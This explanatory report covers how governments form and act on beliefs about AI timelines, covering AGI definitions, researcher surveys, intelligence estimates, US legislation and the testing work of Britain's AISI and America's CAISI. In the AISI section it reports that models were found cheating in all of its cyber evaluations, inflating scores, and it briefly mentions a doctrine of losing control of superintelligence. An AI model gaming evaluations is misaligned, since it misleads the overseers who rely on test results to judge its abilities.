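# How governments form beliefs about AI timelines and how those beliefs shape policy

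## What an AI timeline is and what it means for a government to believe one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of ability or have a defined effect on the world. Governments act on such forecasts, often without writing them down, whenever they make decisions that take years to show results, such as whether to restrict exports of advanced chips, how much electricity to plan for data centres, what work to train young people for, and whether to open talks on arms control. A ministry that expects machines to match human experts by 2030 has reason to make these decisions differently from one that expects it in 2060 or never.

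A timeline is most useful as a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many possible dates. A single year is ambiguous. "Human-level AI by 2035" may mean that the forecaster sees an even chance by then, that 2035 is the most likely year, or that planners should be ready by then as a precaution. A defence ministry may care most about when the chance first reaches 10 percent, since even that much risk of a military surprise justifies considerable preparation. A pensions ministry can reasonably plan around the middle of the distribution.

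### What the forecasts are about

Most timelines estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but forecasters define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, uses the term for AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists other definitions, including one that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task and another that requires it to do nearly all of AI research by itself. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and scored AI systems against a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A system could meet one of these definitions years before another, so a forecast of AGI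 means little unless the forecaster states which definition it uses.

Policymakers can avoid the argument by setting thresholds in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, because compute is easier to measure than intelligence. But Sarma and colleagues call this approach crude, because the same amount of compute can produce quite different abilities and developers can stay just under a threshold.

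Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain, but a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters. President Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. "Super Intelligence"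 in a federal text is therefore best read as a synonym for AI, not as evidence of how capable the writers think AI is or will become.

Transformativeness is how much AI changes economic, military and political power, as distinct from when it does so. An early definition by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, which Sarma and colleagues cite, requires a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

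### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even when the definition is settled, forecasts may refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it, though outsiders may have trouble confirming this. The second is deployment, when the ability enters widely used products and ways of working. The third is societal transformation, when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

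The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but reorganizing a factory or a ministry around a chatbot takes much more than signing up for one. Highly capable AI might also shorten the gaps by helping with its own installation, though historical cases can't show whether it will. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI in 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

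Different parts of a government need to plan around different dates. Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, could help someone design a pathogen. Security agencies have to worry from the day it exists. A labour ministry can watch wages and employment and has longer to react, although programmes to support and retrain displaced workers take years of legislation to set up. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

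### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how far wording can move a date. It reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, conducted in the autumn of 2023, some months after the release of GPT-4. For each event, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

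| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers ("full automation of labour") | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two medians are 69 years apart, even though they should be close together, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The 2016 survey found a gap like the one in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2061, but put the same odds on full automation of labour only after 122 years, or about 2138.

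Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap between the answers should not reflect the distance between capability and deployment. Sarma and colleagues read it that way in their RAND text, writing that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that text, and the researchers who checked it missed this error. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They consider it possible that some respondents ignored the instruction. They also suggest that people who had just thought about truck drivers and surgeons one by one may have shifted their expectations, or that "occupation" brings physical work to mind and "task" does not.

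The format of the question mattered too. Respondents asked to give a year for a set probability put the even-odds date for machines overtaking people at every task 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a set year put it 34 years away. In early 2024, an aide could truthfully have told a minister that the experts expected machines to overtake people in about 2040, or 2047, or 2057, or 2116.

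These dates are too old to show what experts think now. The median date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and by early 2026 forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models centred on the 2030s. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 10 percent chance of being able to do every task by 2027, which is weeks away.

### Stated and revealed belief

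A person can hold an AI timeline, but a government is made up of many thousands of people with different jobs, information and incentives, so there are several answers to the question of what it believes.

A government states its beliefs about AI timelines in leaders' remarks, official documents and intelligence assessments. Leaders talk to voters, investors and rival powers, and they risk little by making a prediction. Game theorists call communication with no direct consequences for the speaker cheap talk, and it is credible only to the extent that speaker and listener share interests. Official documents commit a government more, but ministries negotiate the text, which tends to remove any date that someone objects to, and the documents stay in force after the evidence has changed. Intelligence agencies come closest to writing a belief down, because they use estimative language, a fixed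 vocabulary of probability and confidence. However, their assessments are often secret, and no leader has to accept them. Apart from these stated beliefs, a government has revealed beliefs, which are what its budgets, laws and deployments imply that it expects, whatever anyone in it says.

Imagine a mid-sized country whose president tells an investment summit that machines will surpass people within three years. The national AI strategy, which eleven ministries agreed on eighteen months earlier, discusses productivity up to 2040 and never mentions AGI. The intelligence service judges it "unlikely", with low confidence, that anyone will build AGI before 2032. The defence ministry has just ordered crewed fighter aircraft for delivery over twenty years, and the budget for testing AI models pays for nine people. A foreign analyst could use any one of these facts to write a confident report on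 what the country expects, but reports based on different facts would contradict each other.

Spending is hard to interpret, even though it seems the most reliable of these signals. A preparation that costs 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 100 billion is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 1 percent, so an observer can't tell from the purchase whether the buyer believes the probability is 2 percent or 60 percent. More generally, a government that spends *C* to avert a loss *L* reveals only that it puts the probability of that loss above *C*/*L*, and only if averting the loss was its motive. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar problem about technology companies, which invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure but may be doing so because falling behind a rival would be ruinous, without having concluded that transformative AI is near. Governments also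 have other motives for spending, such as jobs and prestige.

A lack of spending can also be informative. In July 2025 U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI, which it defined as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Much of the bill's text became law that December in the annual defence policy act, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must analyse the forecast paths to AGI "across multiple time horizons" and report by 31 January 2027, but the section, unlike the bill, does not define AGI.

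On paper, Congress takes AGI seriously enough to require a dozen or so of the Pentagon's most senior officials to spend time on it. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the section provides no dedicated staff or budget. They also found no public sign that the committee existed by 30 June 2026, three months after the legal deadline for setting it up. The missing budget is better evidence of weak commitment than the lack of any public sign, because the Pentagon had no duty to announce the committee.

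### Date, effect and control

People who talk about "short" and "long" timelines often conflate when AI of a given ability will arrive with how transformative it will be. Beliefs about the two can vary independently. A government might expect AGI within three years and still think that law, habit and the slow replacement of machinery will keep its effects manageable, while another might expect little change for decades and then a complete upheaval.

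A further belief concerns how hard advanced AI is to control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines and shows why this belief needs separate treatment. Adherents of the "dominance" doctrine believe that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Adherents of the "extinction" doctrine believe that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose its power for good. The two groups largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers can keep it under control. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance or ending civilisation. As Amadori and colleagues acknowledge,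 the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp, and many experts hedge across them.

If we set control aside for now, date and effect give four combinations, each with a policy that would suit a government confident that it was right. "Early" and "late" refer to when the capability arrives.

| | Transformative: AI shifts the balance of power | Ordinary: AI spreads as earlier technologies did |
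|---|---|---|
| **Early** (within about five years) | Treat AI as a security emergency: test frontier models before release, protect laboratories from theft, write contingency plans, open talks with rivals at once | Help firms and public services adopt AI, support displaced workers, apply existing law to new harms |
| **Late** (after decades) | Build expertise, testing capacity and channels to rivals; agree on triggers for stronger measures | Fund research and education, regulate sector by sector, decide most things once effects are visible |

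A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, at which a government will start or reconsider a policy.

An "ordinary" technology can still have large effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Such technologies can change the balance among the great powers, though slowly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their whole economy over those that invented it. The line between the columns is also blurred. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations, more than capabilities, to set the pace of change. On their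 view, a capability could arrive early and still take a long time to transform society, so a government would have time to act on many of the recommendations in the bottom row.

No government has grounds to be sure which cell it is in. A government that thinks in probabilities puts some weight on each, which gives it a reason to hedge by choosing policies that do tolerably well whether AI becomes transformative soon, later or not at all.

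A government's beliefs about whether AI can be controlled matter most when it expects AI to be transformative and to arrive soon. If it expects superintelligence soon and thinks it can be controlled, it has a reason to build it first. If it thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, it has a reason to stop everyone, including itself, from building it. Surveying governments only about their timelines would not reveal this difference.

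### From forecast to foreign response

Expectations about AI affect international politics in four steps. First, sources such as intelligence agencies, government testing institutes, companies and independent forecasters offer their expectations. Second, officials accept some of these and ignore the rest, and so form an official belief, though they remain divided among themselves. Third, that belief shapes policy, alongside money, law and domestic politics. Fourth, other states respond to what they can observe, mostly speeches and spending, and have to guess from these what belief lies behind the policy. A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Agreements can ease it, but they depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

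Forecasts also help shape what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a government that expects AGI by 2030 and funds its laboratories accordingly may bring the date forward. Its rivals' analysts will then see faster progress and may well report it as independent evidence that AGI is close.

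## How intelligence agencies assess the pace of AI

The public record of US intelligence agencies, which is fuller than most, contains no estimate of when a rival will build AGI. Such an estimate would seem to be their job, since intelligence agencies exist to tell leaders what is happening abroad and what is likely to happen next. It is missing partly because AI fits badly into the way agencies produce estimates, and partly because, until recently, hardly anyone with authority over them had asked for one.

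### How agencies make an estimate

The most formal American intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the combined view of the country's intelligence agencies on a single question. It is written by the National Intelligence Council, which is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the body that coordinates 18 agencies and offices. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes the council's senior officers as the government's leading experts on their subjects, who must condense a large and confusing body of agency views and sources.

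An estimate starts with a question, usually from the White House, a department or Congress, and its wording shapes the answer. Analysts asked "When will China build AGI?" are being told to assume that China is trying to, while analysts asked "How will China use AI over the next five years?" can leave AGI out. The agencies then collect evidence by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, photographing sites from space and reading openly available material. Analysts weigh the evidence, and one of them writes a draft that representatives of the other agencies review and debate. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote. This coordination catches mistakes and shows leaders where the experts differ, but it takes time and favours wording that every agency can accept.

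The last step is to deliver the assessment to policymakers. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's analysis in its early years, thought analysts should stand behind policymakers "with the book opened at the right page", but policymakers don't have to look. Griffin recounts that the council judged even a large American assault unlikely to remove Iran's rulers, and that the administration would not say whether anyone had told President Trump this before the United States attacked in February 2026. An estimate of AI progress could also be disregarded, especially if company executives reach the president first.

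### Putting probability into words

In 1951, Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." When Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. US intelligence agencies now share a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. Britain has a similar scale.

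| US expression | US band | British expression | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
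| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts report their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, so an analyst can judge an event very likely but have low confidence because the judgement rests on a single informant.

For AI timelines, the probability bands are widest where a planner needs detail. Suppose a defence ministry will begin serious preparations once the chance of a rival's AGI by 2030 reaches 10 percent. "Very unlikely" covers everything from 5 to 20 percent, so the phrase doesn't tell the ministry whether to begin. A busy minister who hears "almost no chance" will probably take it to mean no, even where a cheap precaution would still be worth taking. A single judgement also gives only one point on the probability distribution, while separate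 judgements for, say, 2028, 2032 and 2040 would be enough to sketch the whole curve.

### Two Cold War tests

Declassified documents show that American analysts have tried before to predict when a rival would make a technological breakthrough. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce an atomic bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By July 1949 the agencies had narrowed this to an earliest possible date of mid-1950 and a most probable date of mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September repeated the mid-1950 and mid-1953 dates, although an American aircraft had picked up fallout from the test more than two weeks earlier.

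The Soviet bomb arrived four years before the date analysts had thought most probable and ten months before the earliest date they had thought possible. The first error is forgivable in a long forecast, but the second was worse because analysts give an earliest date so that leaders can prepare for a bad surprise. With few sources inside the Soviet programme, the analysts had relied on indirect signs such as uranium supplies. They also made too little allowance for what Soviet spies had taken from the American project. Theft and copying could also upset AI forecasts, since a rival that can steal or copy a leading model can skip years of its own research.

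A decade later the agencies erred in the opposite direction. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap" that such figures implied. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably about four.

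The analysts in the missile case were right that the Soviet Union could build the weapon, which it had first tested in 1957, but they overestimated how many it wanted. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, a claim he could make whether or not it was true. Many in Washington assumed that Moscow would build a large force as fast as it could because they would have done so in its place. The Soviet leadership instead deployed very few of its clumsy first model and waited for better ones. Institutional interests also influenced the estimates. Air Force intelligence, whose service was asking for more bombers and missiles, generally argued for higher figures than the Army and Navy did.

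Two cases are too few to yield a correction factor, and these two would imply corrections in opposite directions. They do suggest that intelligence agencies should give wider ranges than their analysts think necessary, and should estimate what a rival can do separately from what it will choose to do.

### Why AI is harder

No instrument can detect the arrival of AGI the way one can detect a nuclear test, which shakes the ground. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes how a monitoring station in Kazakhstan detected a Chinese test on 22 June 2020, despite China's efforts to hide its testing. AGI has so many definitions that a company's own staff could spend months disagreeing about whether they had built it. For now, intelligence collectors would have to choose among proxies such as chip purchases,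 electricity use, the movements of leading researchers and the test scores of released models.

The best evidence is also held by private companies, and many of the most important ones are American. US foreign intelligence agencies are generally not allowed to spy on American firms. The Senate committee's bill would restrict them further by limiting the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. But to judge how far behind China is, analysts need to know how advanced the leading laboratories are, and those laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released. US analysts may therefore find it easier to get secret information about a Chinese laboratory than about an American one.

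The committee has noticed part of this problem. It wants a three-year pilot programme through which the National Security Agency would share intelligence with frontier developers, a fellowship that would place intelligence officers in technology companies, and faster security clearances for leading AI researchers. It also directs counterintelligence officials to set up a two-way exchange with AI companies and to ask them about foreign misuse of their products, break-ins, the copying of models and sabotage. Those topics do not include how fast the companies expect their own systems to improve. An officer on a fellowship would probably learn a good deal about that informally, but the exchange is meant to protect the technology and would not produce a forecast.

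Mirror imaging is the assumption that a rival has the same goals as the analyst's own side and reasons the same way. It distorted the missile estimates and could easily distort estimates of AI progress. Several American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. An analyst used to this may assume that China's leaders have the same goal, and mistake a large Chinese data centre built to run chatbots and factory software for an attempt to reach it. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake, finding little about AGI in Chinese speeches and concluding that nobody there is pursuing it, when a few well-funded laboratories could be doing so with official tolerance.

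Intelligence agencies can take months to coordinate a formal estimate, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. An estimate's description of the best existing system may therefore be out of date by the time every agency has agreed to it.

### What the US agencies have published

Congress requires the agencies to report each year on worldwide threats. The latest edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), uses information available up to 14 March 2026 and concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". It calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", reports that militaries have already used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts, and says that humans must keep control of the machines. It names China as the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by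 2030. The 34-page report does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The 2030 date is a goal the Chinese government set in a 2017 plan, and the agencies report it without judging whether China will achieve it. Leadership is also relative, so the date doesn't show how advanced AI will be. China could overtake the United States even if AI stalled, or remain second even if both countries built AGI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the 2025 edition as describing a Chinese strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". The 2026 edition gives AI much more space, but the only date it attaches to AI's progress is still 2030.

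A one-year focus can't fully explain the silence, because the same document includes much longer-range projections on other subjects. ODNI projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It judges that Iran, before the war, could have developed a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 had it decided to. It also assesses that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, a date that had worried officials in Washington for years, and have no fixed timeline for unification.

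The closest comparison is ODNI's treatment of quantum computing on the next page. ODNI defines a threshold, a machine able to break the encryption that protects bank transactions and state secrets. It states that no country has yet built one, calls the timeframe unclear and lists the obstacles. Policymakers learn from this what event to watch for and that the agencies don't know when it will come. The AI pages neither define a threshold nor acknowledge uncertainty about timing. They state flatly that AI's effects will grow, without the standard probability terms, such as "probably" and "almost certainly", that appear throughout the passages on China, cyber attacks and terrorism. The agencies may well have said more in secret, since ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting and the public text shows only what they were willing to publish.

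The National Intelligence Council used to publish longer-range forecasts in a separate public report, Global Trends, which looked about twenty years ahead and came out roughly every four years from the late 1990s. The last edition, Global Trends 2040, appeared in March 2021. It forecast that AI would reach into almost every part of life by 2040 and described AGI as a system that might one day match or exceed human understanding, without saying when. The report predates ChatGPT, and a new edition in 2025 would have been the natural place to revisit the question.

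No new edition of *Global Trends* appeared. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the National Intelligence Council that wrote it. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she closed the group because it had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. The *Fact Sheet* also says that her team reviewed the draft of the 2025 report and found that it violated professional standards of analysis and conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

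Critics rejected this account. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever followed a political agenda and called the attack on its authors offensive, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials thought the real objection was to the report's treatment of climate change. Sullivan had his own administration's record to defend, but the official case is also weak. The fact sheet doesn't identify any passage that broke the standards, and conflicting with the president's priorities isn't an analytic fault, since Directive 203 itself requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without seeing the draft.

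Nothing suggests that AI played a part in the decision, but the closure removed the only American intelligence team regularly tasked with publishing assessments of the decades ahead, at a time when forecasts of AGI were moving into the 2030s. Gabbard also told the agencies' research arm to fund work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. Griffin reports that several of the council's senior staff left in June 2026 amid further cuts under an acting director. The council could still take on long-range AI work, but with fewer people.

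### What Congress has asked for

Congress gave its clearest instruction to study the path to AGI to the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, grew out of a bill that Senator Rounds introduced in July 2025. The bill would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and told it to assess the trajectory of US adversaries "towards the goal of achieving an artificial general intelligence", which assumes they have that goal. The enacted version refers instead to "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries, among their other uses of AI. This allows the committee to find that a rival isn't pursuing AGI, and so guards a little against mirror imaging.

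The enacted law requires more forecasting than the bill did. It calls for analysis of the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models, where the bill referred to their "current trajectory". But the law omits the bill's definition of AGI, so the committee will have to supply its own before it can make forecasts. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* relied on IBM's definition to explain the committee's purpose.

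The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, who sits on the committee, can share what the military agencies know, but the section gives no task to the CIA or the National Intelligence Council. The committee must meet at least once every three months, publish the unclassified part of its report, and dissolve at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle hard questions. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary in March 2026 to stress the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

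The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further in places, though mostly not on timing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's public report describes no provision that would require the agencies to assess rivals' progress toward AGI, but the bill's classified annex might contain one. One provision would write Directive 203 into law, which would give any future AI estimate a firmer standard to meet. Another would require an intelligence report at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of advanced AI technology. To write such a report well, analysts would need some idea of what the buyer could build with the chips and how soon. The committee would require the report to cover end uses, safeguards and onward sales, but not how soon the buyer could build it. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026, with AI among its priorities (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027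 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

The most direct proposal is an amendment to the House defence bill that Representative Pat Harrigan filed in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have a dedicated Pentagon cell continuously track the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI and keep a secret database of Chinese military AI programmes, including "assessed capability timelines". To address the missing threshold, it defines AGI by expert-level performance in fields such as weapons design, cyber attack and AI's own improvement, and tells the Pentagon to work out tiers of AGI that would guide what intelligence officers collect. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time inside leading AI laboratories, which would help them get evidence that only companies hold.

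Much of this text came from outside government. The advocacy group With Honor Action (2026), which works with military veterans in Congress, had sent senators a nearly identical draft in March. It also asked them to add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would extend the requirement for that report to January 2032, so Congress could use it to get a yearly assessment of that progress. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. Basumallik and colleagues had found provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities in earlier drafts of the bills.

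### Britain and the use of forecasting platforms

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee does similar work to the American council. Senior policy officials sit on it beside the heads of the intelligence agencies, so the people who will use an assessment help to agree on it. This makes the assessment harder for them to ignore, but it also makes the analysis less independent of policy. The committee rarely publishes its assessments and has not released a date for AGI.

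Since April 2020 the British government has also run an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Officials give percentage forecasts on questions with fixed closing dates and revise them as news comes in. In its first year about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. US agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. The Senate committee now wants to bar people with clearances from betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they have secret information. The proposed ban exempts authorised intelligence work, so it would not stop the agencies from reviving their internal market.

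Forecasting platforms use numerical probabilities instead of verbal terms that each cover a wide range, and they score each forecast against the outcome. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64, where lower is better. Scores over many questions show whose judgement has been reliable, which readers can't tell from the coordinated text of an intelligence estimate.

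AGI is an awkward subject for a system that scores forecasts. Organisers have to decide in advance what would count as AGI, and they can't score a forecast about 2035 until then. They can instead ask questions that will be settled within months, such as whether a Chinese company will release a model that reaches a given test score by June, or how many advanced chips a Chinese factory will produce this year. Fifty questions like these would give a minister some evidence about whose longer forecasts to take seriously, although nobody has shown that skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to decades.

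## What government testing institutes and foresight units contribute

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models directly, which gives officials evidence that intelligence agencies struggle to get from domestic companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. They publish rates of progress and gaps between countries but no date for AGI, which readers can estimate from these findings only by adding assumptions.

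### How governments get access

Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's help because anyone can download its trained parameters. CAISI tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, running it on cloud servers. The leading American models are closed, so a government can test them before release only if the developer agrees. Several developers have agreed. AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and in 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

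On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the US government this kind of access. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become a foundation for stronger oversight. Stocktwits' *Trump Signs Executive Order For Early Government Access To Advanced AI Models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that industry had pushed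 for 14.

Thirty days is probably enough to test a model. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needs at least one to two weeks for its standard evaluation, so 14 days would have left little time to deal with problems. But a month gives little advance warning. Forecasting would benefit more from testing many models in the same way over several years, which requires most developers to keep volunteering. Even then, officials would have a trend in cyber ability rather than general ability, and the labour and education departments might never see the classified results.

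Companies that grant access can still restrict what outsiders publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That estimate matters to AI forecasters, but outsiders have to take much of the case for it on trust. A government institute could show ministers more in confidence, but legislators and other states would have the same difficulty checking such an estimate.

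### How AISI turns tests into a trend

AISI tests models on cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of their safeguards and their influence over people, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). For its first two years, AISI shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview in December 2025.

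The institute's clearest evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from cyber security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a set of self-contained hacking tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need. Staff timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. They used each model's successes and failures to calculate its time horizon, the length of task it would complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. They fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

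In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

By then the test had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models failed too rarely for AISI to estimate one. A low limit keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a determined user could do, and AISI has since shown that raising such limits changes how fast the best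 models appear to improve. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores unless testers catch it.

Harder tests help for a while. AISI also uses two simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six out of ten attempts. It completed the attack on the other, which no model had done before, in three out of ten. Neither network had active defenders, so the results do not show how the model would fare against a well-protected bank.

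### How far China is behind

CAISI's work bears on a different question, the distance between American and Chinese models. It treats models as students and test items as exam questions, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

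CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. DeepSeek's score was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese model eight months behind the frontier.

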